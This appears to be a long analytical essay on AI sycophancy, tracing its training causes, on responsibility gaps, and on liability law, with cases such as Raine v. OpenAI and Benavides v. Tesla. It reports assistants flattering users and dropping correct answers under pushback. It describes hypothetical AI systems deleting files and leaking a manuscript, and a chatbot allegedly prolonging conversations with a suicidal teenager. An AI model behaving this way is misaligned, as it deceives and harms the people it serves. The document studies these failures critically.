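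Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that studies of sycophancy's origin are hard to compare because they use different definitions and judges. They count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. By that standard, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The deploying company adds that profile to the conversation, so an investigator who examined only the training data would miss its effect.

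### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Behaviour learned through reinforcement learning is harder to trace because there is no fixed list of answers to search. The model writes its own attempts, called *rollouts*, and each attempt depends on what the model learned from earlier ones. Xiao and Aranguri had not tested their method on this kind of training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) released BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution methods in reinforcement learning, and used it to check several gradient-based methods on a behaviour with a known cause.

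Nautiyal taught a small model to answer one made-up word with another. Ten examples introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it over 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the attempts that contained the made-up reply received a large bonus. In earlier runs with a similar set-up, the attempts that received the bonus helped cause the behaviour. Retraining without them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing.

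Nautiyal found that ranking the attempts by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour under investigation, beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs. The attribution methods had seemed to work because about 40% of the attempts they ranked highest were among the boosted ones, compared with about 9% by chance. The gradient-size ranking also did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance.

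The reason lies in how this form of reinforcement learning calculates its updates. The model makes four attempts at each prompt, and the training program compares each score with the average of the four:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all four attempts score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one of them gets a bonus of 8, the scores become 9, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The boosted attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the bonus produces a gradient where there would have been none. A method that selects training steps by gradient size will therefore tend to pick steps with a bonus, whatever the bonus was for.

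The methods had mostly identified the steps in which the model learned something. They did no better than chance at picking out the boosted attempts within those steps. The test's design caused some of that failure, because it recorded one gradient for all the attempts in a step, so the methods could not tell those attempts apart.

Nautiyal therefore also measured individual attempts, newly generated from a saved checkpoint. By then the model gave the made-up reply in most of its answers, so simply measuring the probability it assigned to its own words identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradients did. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the results varied between runs. The direction of the gradient did better than chance in two runs out of three, but in one of those two, a new set of attempts from the same checkpoint gave the opposite result. A single experiment could therefore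 have appeared to succeed or fail.

This small study used one model of 1.5 billion parameters, three training runs and one planted word, so it cannot show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally. But it is a good reason to compare any attribution method with a ranking by gradient size, and to repeat the experiment before changing a model because of the result. Xiao and Aranguri's result on OLMo 2 is less open to this objection, since their score ignores the length of the vectors and they retrained the model to check it.

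In all three runs, Nautiyal did find that the gradient pointed in the expected direction when measured on the made-up reply alone instead of the whole answer. Methods that score individual words may therefore work better than those that score whole attempts. That would help with a habit like mentioning goblins. Flattery would be harder because it can run through an entire answer without depending on any particular word.

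## Whether anyone is responsible for an objective nobody chose

Nobody at the Allen Institute intended Olmo 3 to back down when a user asked "Are you sure?". Its developers had followed a sensible rule of thumb about which model's answers to prefer. If a model trained this way gave up a correct answer about someone's medication and that person was harmed, researchers could identify the design choice that caused it. That would not settle whether anyone was responsible for the harm, and some philosophers think that in cases like this, sometimes nobody is.

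### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this view in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary objects. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode and the user had no control over that. Occasionally nobody is responsible. A technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole through no fault of his own, and society bears the cost.

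Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common. With a premise that Robert Sparrow later defended at length, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines can neither predict nor control particular things that these machines do.
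3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So for some of the harm these machines cause, nobody is responsible.

Matthias supports the claim about prediction by comparing kinds of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect it and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, so its makers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. If it keeps learning after delivery, people and places its makers never see will also shape it. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks society could avoid the problem by giving up these machines, but he does not consider that realistic.

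*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. As the aircraft learns more from its own experience, blaming its programmers becomes more like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

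The commanding officer is the next candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the choice. Punishing the weapon itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people might pity. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be held responsible for their decisions, even though the decisions are real and their commanders don't fully control them. He holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

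### How much control is enough

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and tries to minimise waiting times. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks nobody can justly hold it responsible.

But the manufacturer could have predicted that some people would have very long waits. Suppose the lifts carry 600 other passengers that morning and, by neglecting the 34th floor, cut each one's wait from 34 seconds to 30. That saves 40 minutes in total, ten more than the executive lost, so the lifts did well at minimising total waiting time. If the engineers had set the system to minimise the sum of the squares of the waits, the executive's 1,800 seconds would have added 3,240,000 to the score, while the other passengers' shorter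 waits would have taken off only 153,600. In this version, somebody chose the target that made the executive's long wait worthwhile, even though nobody chose the wait itself.

Matthias replies to arguments from statistics that knowing 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. But people are often held responsible for a kind of harm they could foresee, even if, as with the lifts, they couldn't tell who would suffer it. A restaurant that leaves fish in the sun all afternoon is responsible if a customer falls ill, though it couldn't have known which one would. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

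His other examples vary in how well they support the argument. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a child. Here too, the designers had apparently rewarded performance without giving enough weight to safety. A system that diagnoses lung cancer raises false alarms because its designers preferred them to missed cancers, which is a defensible choice. The best example is a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is easy to cross from pictures of terrain it has already crossed, then drives into a hole. No target was obviously wrong, and the vehicle learned from ground that its programmers had never seen. The responsibility gap is therefore more plausible for goal misgeneralisation than for a misspecified objective, which someone usually chose.

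Developers of chat assistants also tend to have more control than the maker of Matthias's lifts. An assistant's parameters usually stay fixed between releases, so the company can test each version for kinds of behaviour before release, even though it can't test every conversation. It can also withdraw a version that behaves badly, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes an automated car factory whose robots find a part missing and build a makeshift one from what they have. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the start button responsible for everything that follows. But he denies that the robots decided anything, since they ran a program that somebody had designed to adapt. That shifts attention to the designers, who chose how much improvisation to allow.

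### Answering for a harm without being guilty

Some philosophers question whether responsibility requires control. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener says that the driver is *answerable* because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The child's parents may ask him to explain himself, and he owes them a reply, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. If he shows that he took proper care, he escapes blame.

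Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason one fails to act on still gives one reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the lorry driver, the next best thing includes giving the family an answer. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement.

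If the lorry drives itself, many people may meet Kiener's two conditions, including software engineers, testers, the designers of the warning display and the user. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap.

This doesn't quite refute Matthias, who asked whom we could justly hold responsible in a sense that includes liability. The family might receive many honest explanations and still have nobody to blame. But a duty to explain may be more useful for repair than blame is. An answer in Kiener's sense must give the person's reasons as well as the chain of causes. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update did some of both. It described how the reward signals had probably combined, which helps engineers, and admitted that launching despite the testers' doubts was the wrong decision, which helps whoever designs the launch process.

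A role can also make someone answerable. According to Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for a military robot in advance. Consent makes this less unfair than Sparrow feared. It would do little to get the robot repaired if the volunteer were a general who had never seen the training code, but it would help more if the volunteer had authority over the reward weights.

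An AI agent might have no such person. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They would let courts treat it much as maritime law treats a ship, which the authorities can seize and sell to pay a claim when its owner cannot be reached. A court could take the agent's money or freeze its software, and neither step requires the agent to suffer. These steps would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted justice for the dead, but freezing the software would at least stop the harm.

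Others deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and Calderonio lists Peter Königs as also rejecting it. Calderonio also judges that neither the appeal to answerability nor the attempt to preserve human control has won general agreement. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. If two patients need the only ventilator, any choice will be terrible for somebody, and handing the choice to a machine could spare a doctor a burden she may otherwise carry for years.

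Danaher's argument has some force for the doctor at the bedside, but less for whoever designed the machine, because the machine needs a rule for ranking patients. Someone has to decide whether that rule favours the younger patient or the one more likely to survive. Delegation spares the doctor a decision that someone else has already made under less pressure, and patients have good reason to want that person to explain it.

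### What a diagnosis changes

Suppose investigators prove that the assistant flattered the man with the business plan because one reward signal had too much weight. This would show that the engineer who set the weight could have prevented the harm, but not that she should have foreseen it.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages an agent's responsibility over the situations she thought possible, so it depends on what she believed when she acted. Suppose that in 2025 a careful developer would have given a 2% chance that preferring a much larger model's answers makes an assistant sycophantic, and that after reading the 2026 experiments on Olmo 3 she would give it 60%. If her choice alone would decide the outcome in that situation, her degree of blame for the same act rises from 0.02 to 0.6. A published diagnosis may therefore have little bearing on blame for the harm that prompted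 it but considerably affect blame for the next one, including at other companies.

Evidence about what people should have known usually comes from outside the causal analysis. For GPT-4o, it includes a written policy against sycophancy, testers who said the model felt slightly off, and the absence of any sycophancy test. This evidence would be relevant to blame even if the suspected reward signal turned out not to have caused the sycophancy. In the goblin case, it was reasonable for OpenAI not to be alarmed by the early rise in the word's use, because the word was harmless.

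*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a gap is defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. That distinction applies here because a good diagnosis can show who did what, but it can't give anyone control they lacked at the time. A diagnosis can also help clear people. For example, if swapping the teacher models' labels nearly removes a model's sycophancy, there is little reason to suspect the people who wrote its prompts.

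In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Simple explanations of an AI system's decision did not change how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. When the explanation showed obvious discrimination by race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI. Whether they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought a machine was a suitable target of blame. A simple technical account of a reward signal may therefore not change public blame unless it reveals something people find plainly unfair.

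### Many hands

Most commercial systems have too many possible culprits. Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, when programmers still wrote most software by hand. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

| Barrier | The excuse in older software | Its newer form |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people built the program that no one person answers for it | Different teams choose the data, the target and the model, and often start from a model that another company trained |
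| "Bugs" | All programs have bugs | Statistical systems always make some errors |
| The computer as scapegoat | The computer did it | The model decided, or chance in training did |
| Ownership without liability | The company owns the program, but its licence disclaims any harm | The company keeps the system secret as its property and says the user misused it |

Nissenbaum relied on Feinberg's account of blame, which requires that a person caused the harm and that the action was faulty. When many people work on a system, it is hard to see who caused the harm, and calling errors bugs makes it hard to see that anyone's action was faulty.

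Olmo 3's sycophancy is a fair example of the problem of many hands. The Allen Institute chose the teacher models, but Alibaba had trained them. Either organisation could have reduced the sycophancy, and each could reasonably have thought that was the other's job. Cooper and colleagues think people can solve the technical problem of tracing such harms, and the experiments on the OLMo models support this view, at least where the data is public. They recommend audits at each stage of development instead of a single audit at the end.

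The "bugs" barrier applies to Matthias's argument. He calls errors an unavoidable feature of systems that learn by trial and error, and Nissenbaum warned that people use such statements to avoid blame. Both can be right. Cooper and colleagues discuss a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. It will make about 60 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and its makers can truthfully say that they expected them. But people decided that 94% was good enough and set the threshold that determines how many of the 60 are missed tumours and how many are false alarms.

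What counts as inevitable can also change. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists mostly traced unfair discrimination to biased data and looked for ways to correct it, when they could have dismissed it as intrinsic to machine learning.

Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. People are tempted to do it because the computer is often the immediate cause. Blaming randomness is a subtler mistake. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, and a different order can noticeably change how well a tumour detector works. A missed tumour may then look like bad luck, although the developers could have trained several versions and compared them.

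Secrecy and disclaimers are harder to excuse as honest confusion. Companies have refused independent audits of their systems, citing trade secrecy. When The Irish Times (2023) interviewed Matthias almost twenty years after his paper, he argued that society could not close the responsibility gap without confronting big technology firms, such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people who can afford to break the rules. His complaint there is about power, which a company can use to escape responsibility even when its engineers had all the control that his original argument requires.

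### The nearest human

When nobody accepts blame for an error, it may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this person the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber crash, is the usual example, though her conduct makes it an imperfect one. Sparrow describes a clearer case. A fighter pilot has seconds to act, and a computer shows other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy and the pilot shoots it down, the pilot made the final decision but had no means of checking the information. Leaving that decision to a human does not settle who is responsible for the computer's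 mistake. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar problem in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, where blaming a driver for misusing the system can hide how a misleading name or unclear instructions contributed.

A crumple zone hinders repair because the person who takes the blame can rarely change the system. The pilot can be more careful, but she can't retrain the software that classifies aircraft.

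### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people redistribute blame after assigning some to an AI system and then learning that the law doesn't allow this. They recruited 199 people in the United States through an online research service and asked each to act as a juror in two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted business files after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. The third case involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and the fourth involved a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems.

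The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 put some fault on the AI at least once (36%, 95% interval roughly 30% to 43%). Participants blamed the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm, in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted files, compared with 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and said they would not separately blame the company because it wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Participants who attributed more planning or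 feeling to everyday AI systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

Three jurors who had given identical answers about the manuscript show what could happen next.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

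Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up everyone's share in proportion, so the company's 40 out of the remaining 85 became 47%. Juror C put more fault on the victim and the user and reduced the company's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the company should absorb that whole share, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It went only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If one allows for proportional scaling, so that Juror B's answer no longer counts as leakage, the figure is 26 of 95 answers (27%).

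The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to shift blame onto individuals. The higher one depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which Nguyen and colleagues do not firmly endorse. Even the lower figure needs some caution, because some people would probably have changed their percentages anyway, and the study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice. Real jurors also hear lawyers and argue with one another. But the study shows that removing the AI from the list doesn't automatically return its share of the blame to the company that deployed it.

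In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would affect the payments. Most of them learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies victims compensation if they bear at least half the fault. Few people changed their percentages to get around it. Ten of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only gradual rules. One juror raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it might have to pay the other defendant's share too. The juror justified this by assuming that the company had given assurances about the manuscript's safety, which the case description did not mention.

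### Blaming people's taste for flattery

The dispute over the origin of sycophancy could shift blame in much the same way. If assistants flatter because people like flattery, some blame seems to fall on the raters who preferred agreeable answers and the users who clicked the thumbs-up button. The man who lost his savings may even seem to have got what he wanted. If assistants flatter because developers chose poor examples or badly matched teacher models, the blame seems to shift to the developers.

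Neither causal claim settles who is responsible. A user who clicks thumbs-up means that he liked an answer, and may not know that his click will help train the next model. Raters may be following the company's guidelines. The company decides whether to turn the clicks into a reward, how much weight to give them, and whether to test the result. So even if OpenAI is right that users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, their preference does not excuse the company. Developers' choices can also cause a fault without being careless, as with the reasonable rule of thumb behind Olmo 3.

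People also tend to find causes in what they can examine. Yang and colleagues, who argued against blaming preferences, had few if any human ratings to examine. OpenAI can see what its users click, and it has an interest in an explanation that starts with users. The two explanations may be true of different assistants. An engineer can't do much about people's fondness for praise, but she can reduce the weight of the thumbs-up signal or choose different teachers.

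## Whether liability leads to repair

An engineer may know that giving the thumbs-up signal less weight would make an assistant less flattering, but her employer still has to decide that the work is worth paying for. Legal scholars and economists have long argued that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to fund such repairs. If they are right, making the company liable for the lost savings would both compensate the man with the business plan and get the assistant fixed.

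### The deterrence argument

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the mathematics in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Applied to a fault in an AI system, the argument needs four premises:

1. The party that pays can find the fault.
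2. It can change it.
3. It expects to pay more in damages than the repair would cost.
4. The prospect of paying doesn't drive it to hide what it learns, or to avoid learning it.

If all four hold, the party will repair the fault without a court telling it what to change. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff saw this as an advantage in 1972, because a judge only has to identify the party best placed to weigh the costs and act on the answer, rather than the best precaution. That would suit AI cases, since few judges could say what a reward weight should have been.

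The third premise depends partly on how much of their losses victims recover. Suppose an assistant's flattery causes 40 serious losses a year, averaging $50,000 each, and retraining it with better weights would cost $600,000. A company liable for every loss would owe $2 million a year, so it would retrain. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, the company expects to pay $200,000 a year and saves money in the first year by leaving the fault alone. Retraining covers its cost in that year only if victims recover at least 30% of their losses.

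Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky proposed in 1998 that if a wrongdoer pays for only a fraction *p* of the harm it does, courts should multiply the damages by 1/*p* when they find it liable. If *p* is one in ten, each successful claimant would receive $500,000 and the company would again pay $2 million. This is an economic argument for punitive damages, though juries usually award them out of anger.

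The simplest versions of these models are little help in judging the fourth premise, because they assume that everyone already knows what each precaution costs and prevents. An AI developer has to investigate to find that out, and the investigation creates documents.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claim for *negligence* is about conduct. The claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

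*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. The precaution need not be a repair at the source. A claimant harmed by the GPT-4o update could point to the missing sycophancy test and say nothing about how the reward signals combined.

Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Shavell showed that this can give a company a reason to look for precautions that a court would never think to ask about. Negligence law gives it no such reason, because a company that has met the court's standard of care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. A jury can understand, for example, that nobody tested for flattery, but it will struggle to judge whether a weight of 0.45 was unreasonable when 0.3 would have been fine. The disadvantage is that customers may take less care if somebody else always pays, so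 most strict-liability rules reduce the award when the claimant was careless too.

Strict product liability applies only if the product was defective. American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if the flaw is in every copy, and a warning defect if people weren't told about a danger. The fault that sent Claude's users to the wrong machines resembles a manufacturing defect, and a badly chosen reward is closer to a design defect. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to classify, because the product departs from what its designers intended but does so in every copy.

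| Route | What the claimant has to show about the source | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable precaution that somebody left out would have prevented the harm | Where in training the behaviour arose, if the precaution was a test or a warning |
| Design defect, consumer-expectation test (California) | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this caused the harm | Why it behaved that way |
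| Design defect, risk-benefit test (California) | The design caused the harm; the maker then has to show that its benefits outweigh its risks | Whether anyone was careless |
| EU directive | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the damage; a court may presume either | Why it behaved that way, and sometimes whether experts could ever explain it |

None of these routes requires the claimant to identify the wrong objective. That is fair to injured people, who cannot see the training records, but it means an engineer may learn very little from a verdict about what to fix.

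### The European directive

The European Union has done the most to relieve claimants of having to provide technical proof. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive treats software as a product however it is delivered, including as a cloud service, and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable.

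The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. Three mechanisms make this easier, the first of which is disclosure. According to *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026), a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets by restricting access or allowing redactions, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The claimant's expert might therefore receive both a file of reward weights and an explanation of it.

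Another mechanism is a presumption that the product was defective. According to Chambers' *Defective by Design*, it applies when the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, when the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or when an obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage. Article 10 also lets a court presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

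The last mechanism concerns updates. Manufacturers could formerly avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left their hands. They now lose that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within their control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The rule gives manufacturers a direct reason to repair defects, and it suits a chat assistant much better than a product that can't be updated after sale. Article 7 adds that a product is not defective merely because the company later released a better version or an update, so a repair does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

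The presumptions punish companies that withhold what they know more than companies that never investigated. A developer that traced its assistant's flattery to one reward signal has a damaging document to disclose, while a rival that never looked can hand over everything it has and leave the claimant to rely on the argument from complexity. The directive also keeps, with some national exceptions, a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Before the 2026 experiments on Olmo 3, a developer might have used this defence for sycophancy that came from badly matched teacher models.

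The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that injury now includes medically recognised psychological harm. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination on their own. The man with the business plan could therefore claim for clinical depression caused by his loss, but not for the savings themselves. Patients whom the health algorithm passed over would have to show that their health suffered.

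The AI Liability Directive, a companion law proposed in 2022, might have filled part of that gap. It would have added disclosure and a presumption of causation to negligence claims under national law, including claims against companies that only use AI. Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid worries about over-regulation. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

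Even the surviving directive may take effect at different times in different countries. In June 2026 Hungary was the only member state to have adopted its national law, and ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although the responsible department had said it would be on time. Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until national law implements it, so some people may have to wait to use the new rules. The old rules will still govern products already on the market unless their makers substantially modify them. A developer that substantially retrains an old model may therefore take on stricter liability. This probably won't matter for long, because companies replace their models often.

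### Raine v. OpenAI

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, they allege that his death was the predictable result of design choices, and they claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

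The complaint is unusually specific about how the fault arose. It alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers say that OpenAI's detector flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations, although ChatGPT refused requests that infringed copyright.

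If OpenAI wanted to protect vulnerable users but wrote instructions that kept them talking, it misspecified the objective. The parents' lawyers allege that the company kept users talking on purpose, which would be worse.

The causal claim has weaknesses. Both changes were to the text of the Model Spec, and changing the text doesn't prove that the model changed. The complaint reports that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April and links this to the February revision, but a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more anyway. The complaint also dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. Engineers could test the claim by giving the logged messages to copies of the model from before and after each revision. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to provide those copies, an advantage of litigation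 over reading press reports.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Adam broke terms of service that forbid seeking advice about self-harm, that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts since the age of 11. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to act. The defence matters little for repair, because a rule that users in crisis can be expected to break is a poor safeguard, whoever is liable.

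After the suit was filed, OpenAI introduced parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though it relaxed some restrictions about mental health a month later. Edelson PC calls the measures cosmetic because OpenAI did not restore outright refusal. Refusal may not be the best repair, since a bare "I can't answer that" could leave a desperate person without help, and a group of clinicians had recommended an immediate message directing the user to human help. The changes came within weeks or months, long before any verdict, and bad publicity could have produced them as easily as fear of damages.

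The case has moved slowly. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with eleven similar cases, over the Raines' objection, and paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more suits, which it expected to join the twelve, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. The states rely heavily on allegedly false claims of safety, and some of their examples are financial, including poor tax advice. Such consumer-protection claims may help the man with the business plan more than product law would.

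OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated proceeding, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It has also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). An earlier Florida case against the chatbot company Character Technologies gives limited guidance. The National Law Review interprets the case as treating the chatbot as a product, at least for claims about specific design features, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question was still open when the parties settled. If OpenAI establishes that ChatGPT isn't a product, the families will have to rely mainly on negligence claims and show what the company should have done differently.

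### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated driving system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The facts resemble those of the Uber crash in Tempe, but in this case a civil court examined the company's conduct.

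In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026), citing Electrek, puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that its name and marketing had misled McGee about its safety. The jurors did not have to choose one of these as the cause of the crash or say what Tesla should change.

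Splitting the fault can weaken the incentive to repair. If Tesla's $43 million is 33% of the compensation, the whole loss was about $130 million. Suppose a better system for checking that drivers are watching the road would have cost $80 million and prevented exactly one such crash. Building it would save Tesla money if Tesla had to pay for the whole loss, but not if it paid only a third. McGee, the driver, could have left his phone on the floor, but he could not have built the system.

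The punitive damages more than make up the difference, bringing what Tesla owes to roughly 5.7 times its share of the compensation. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, that multiple would be right if companies paid for about 18% of the harm they caused in this way, though nobody suggests that the jury calculated the award like this. Three state attorneys general want the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

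The appeal was still undecided in November 2026, when Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Groups on both sides have an obvious interest in the outcome. Business groups argue that the award could stifle new products (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*), and an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages safer ones (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

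In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that strengthened the checks on drivers' attention. This was its biggest repair to Autopilot in those years, and it did not come from this lawsuit. The jury gave its verdict twenty months after the recall and more than six years after the crash.

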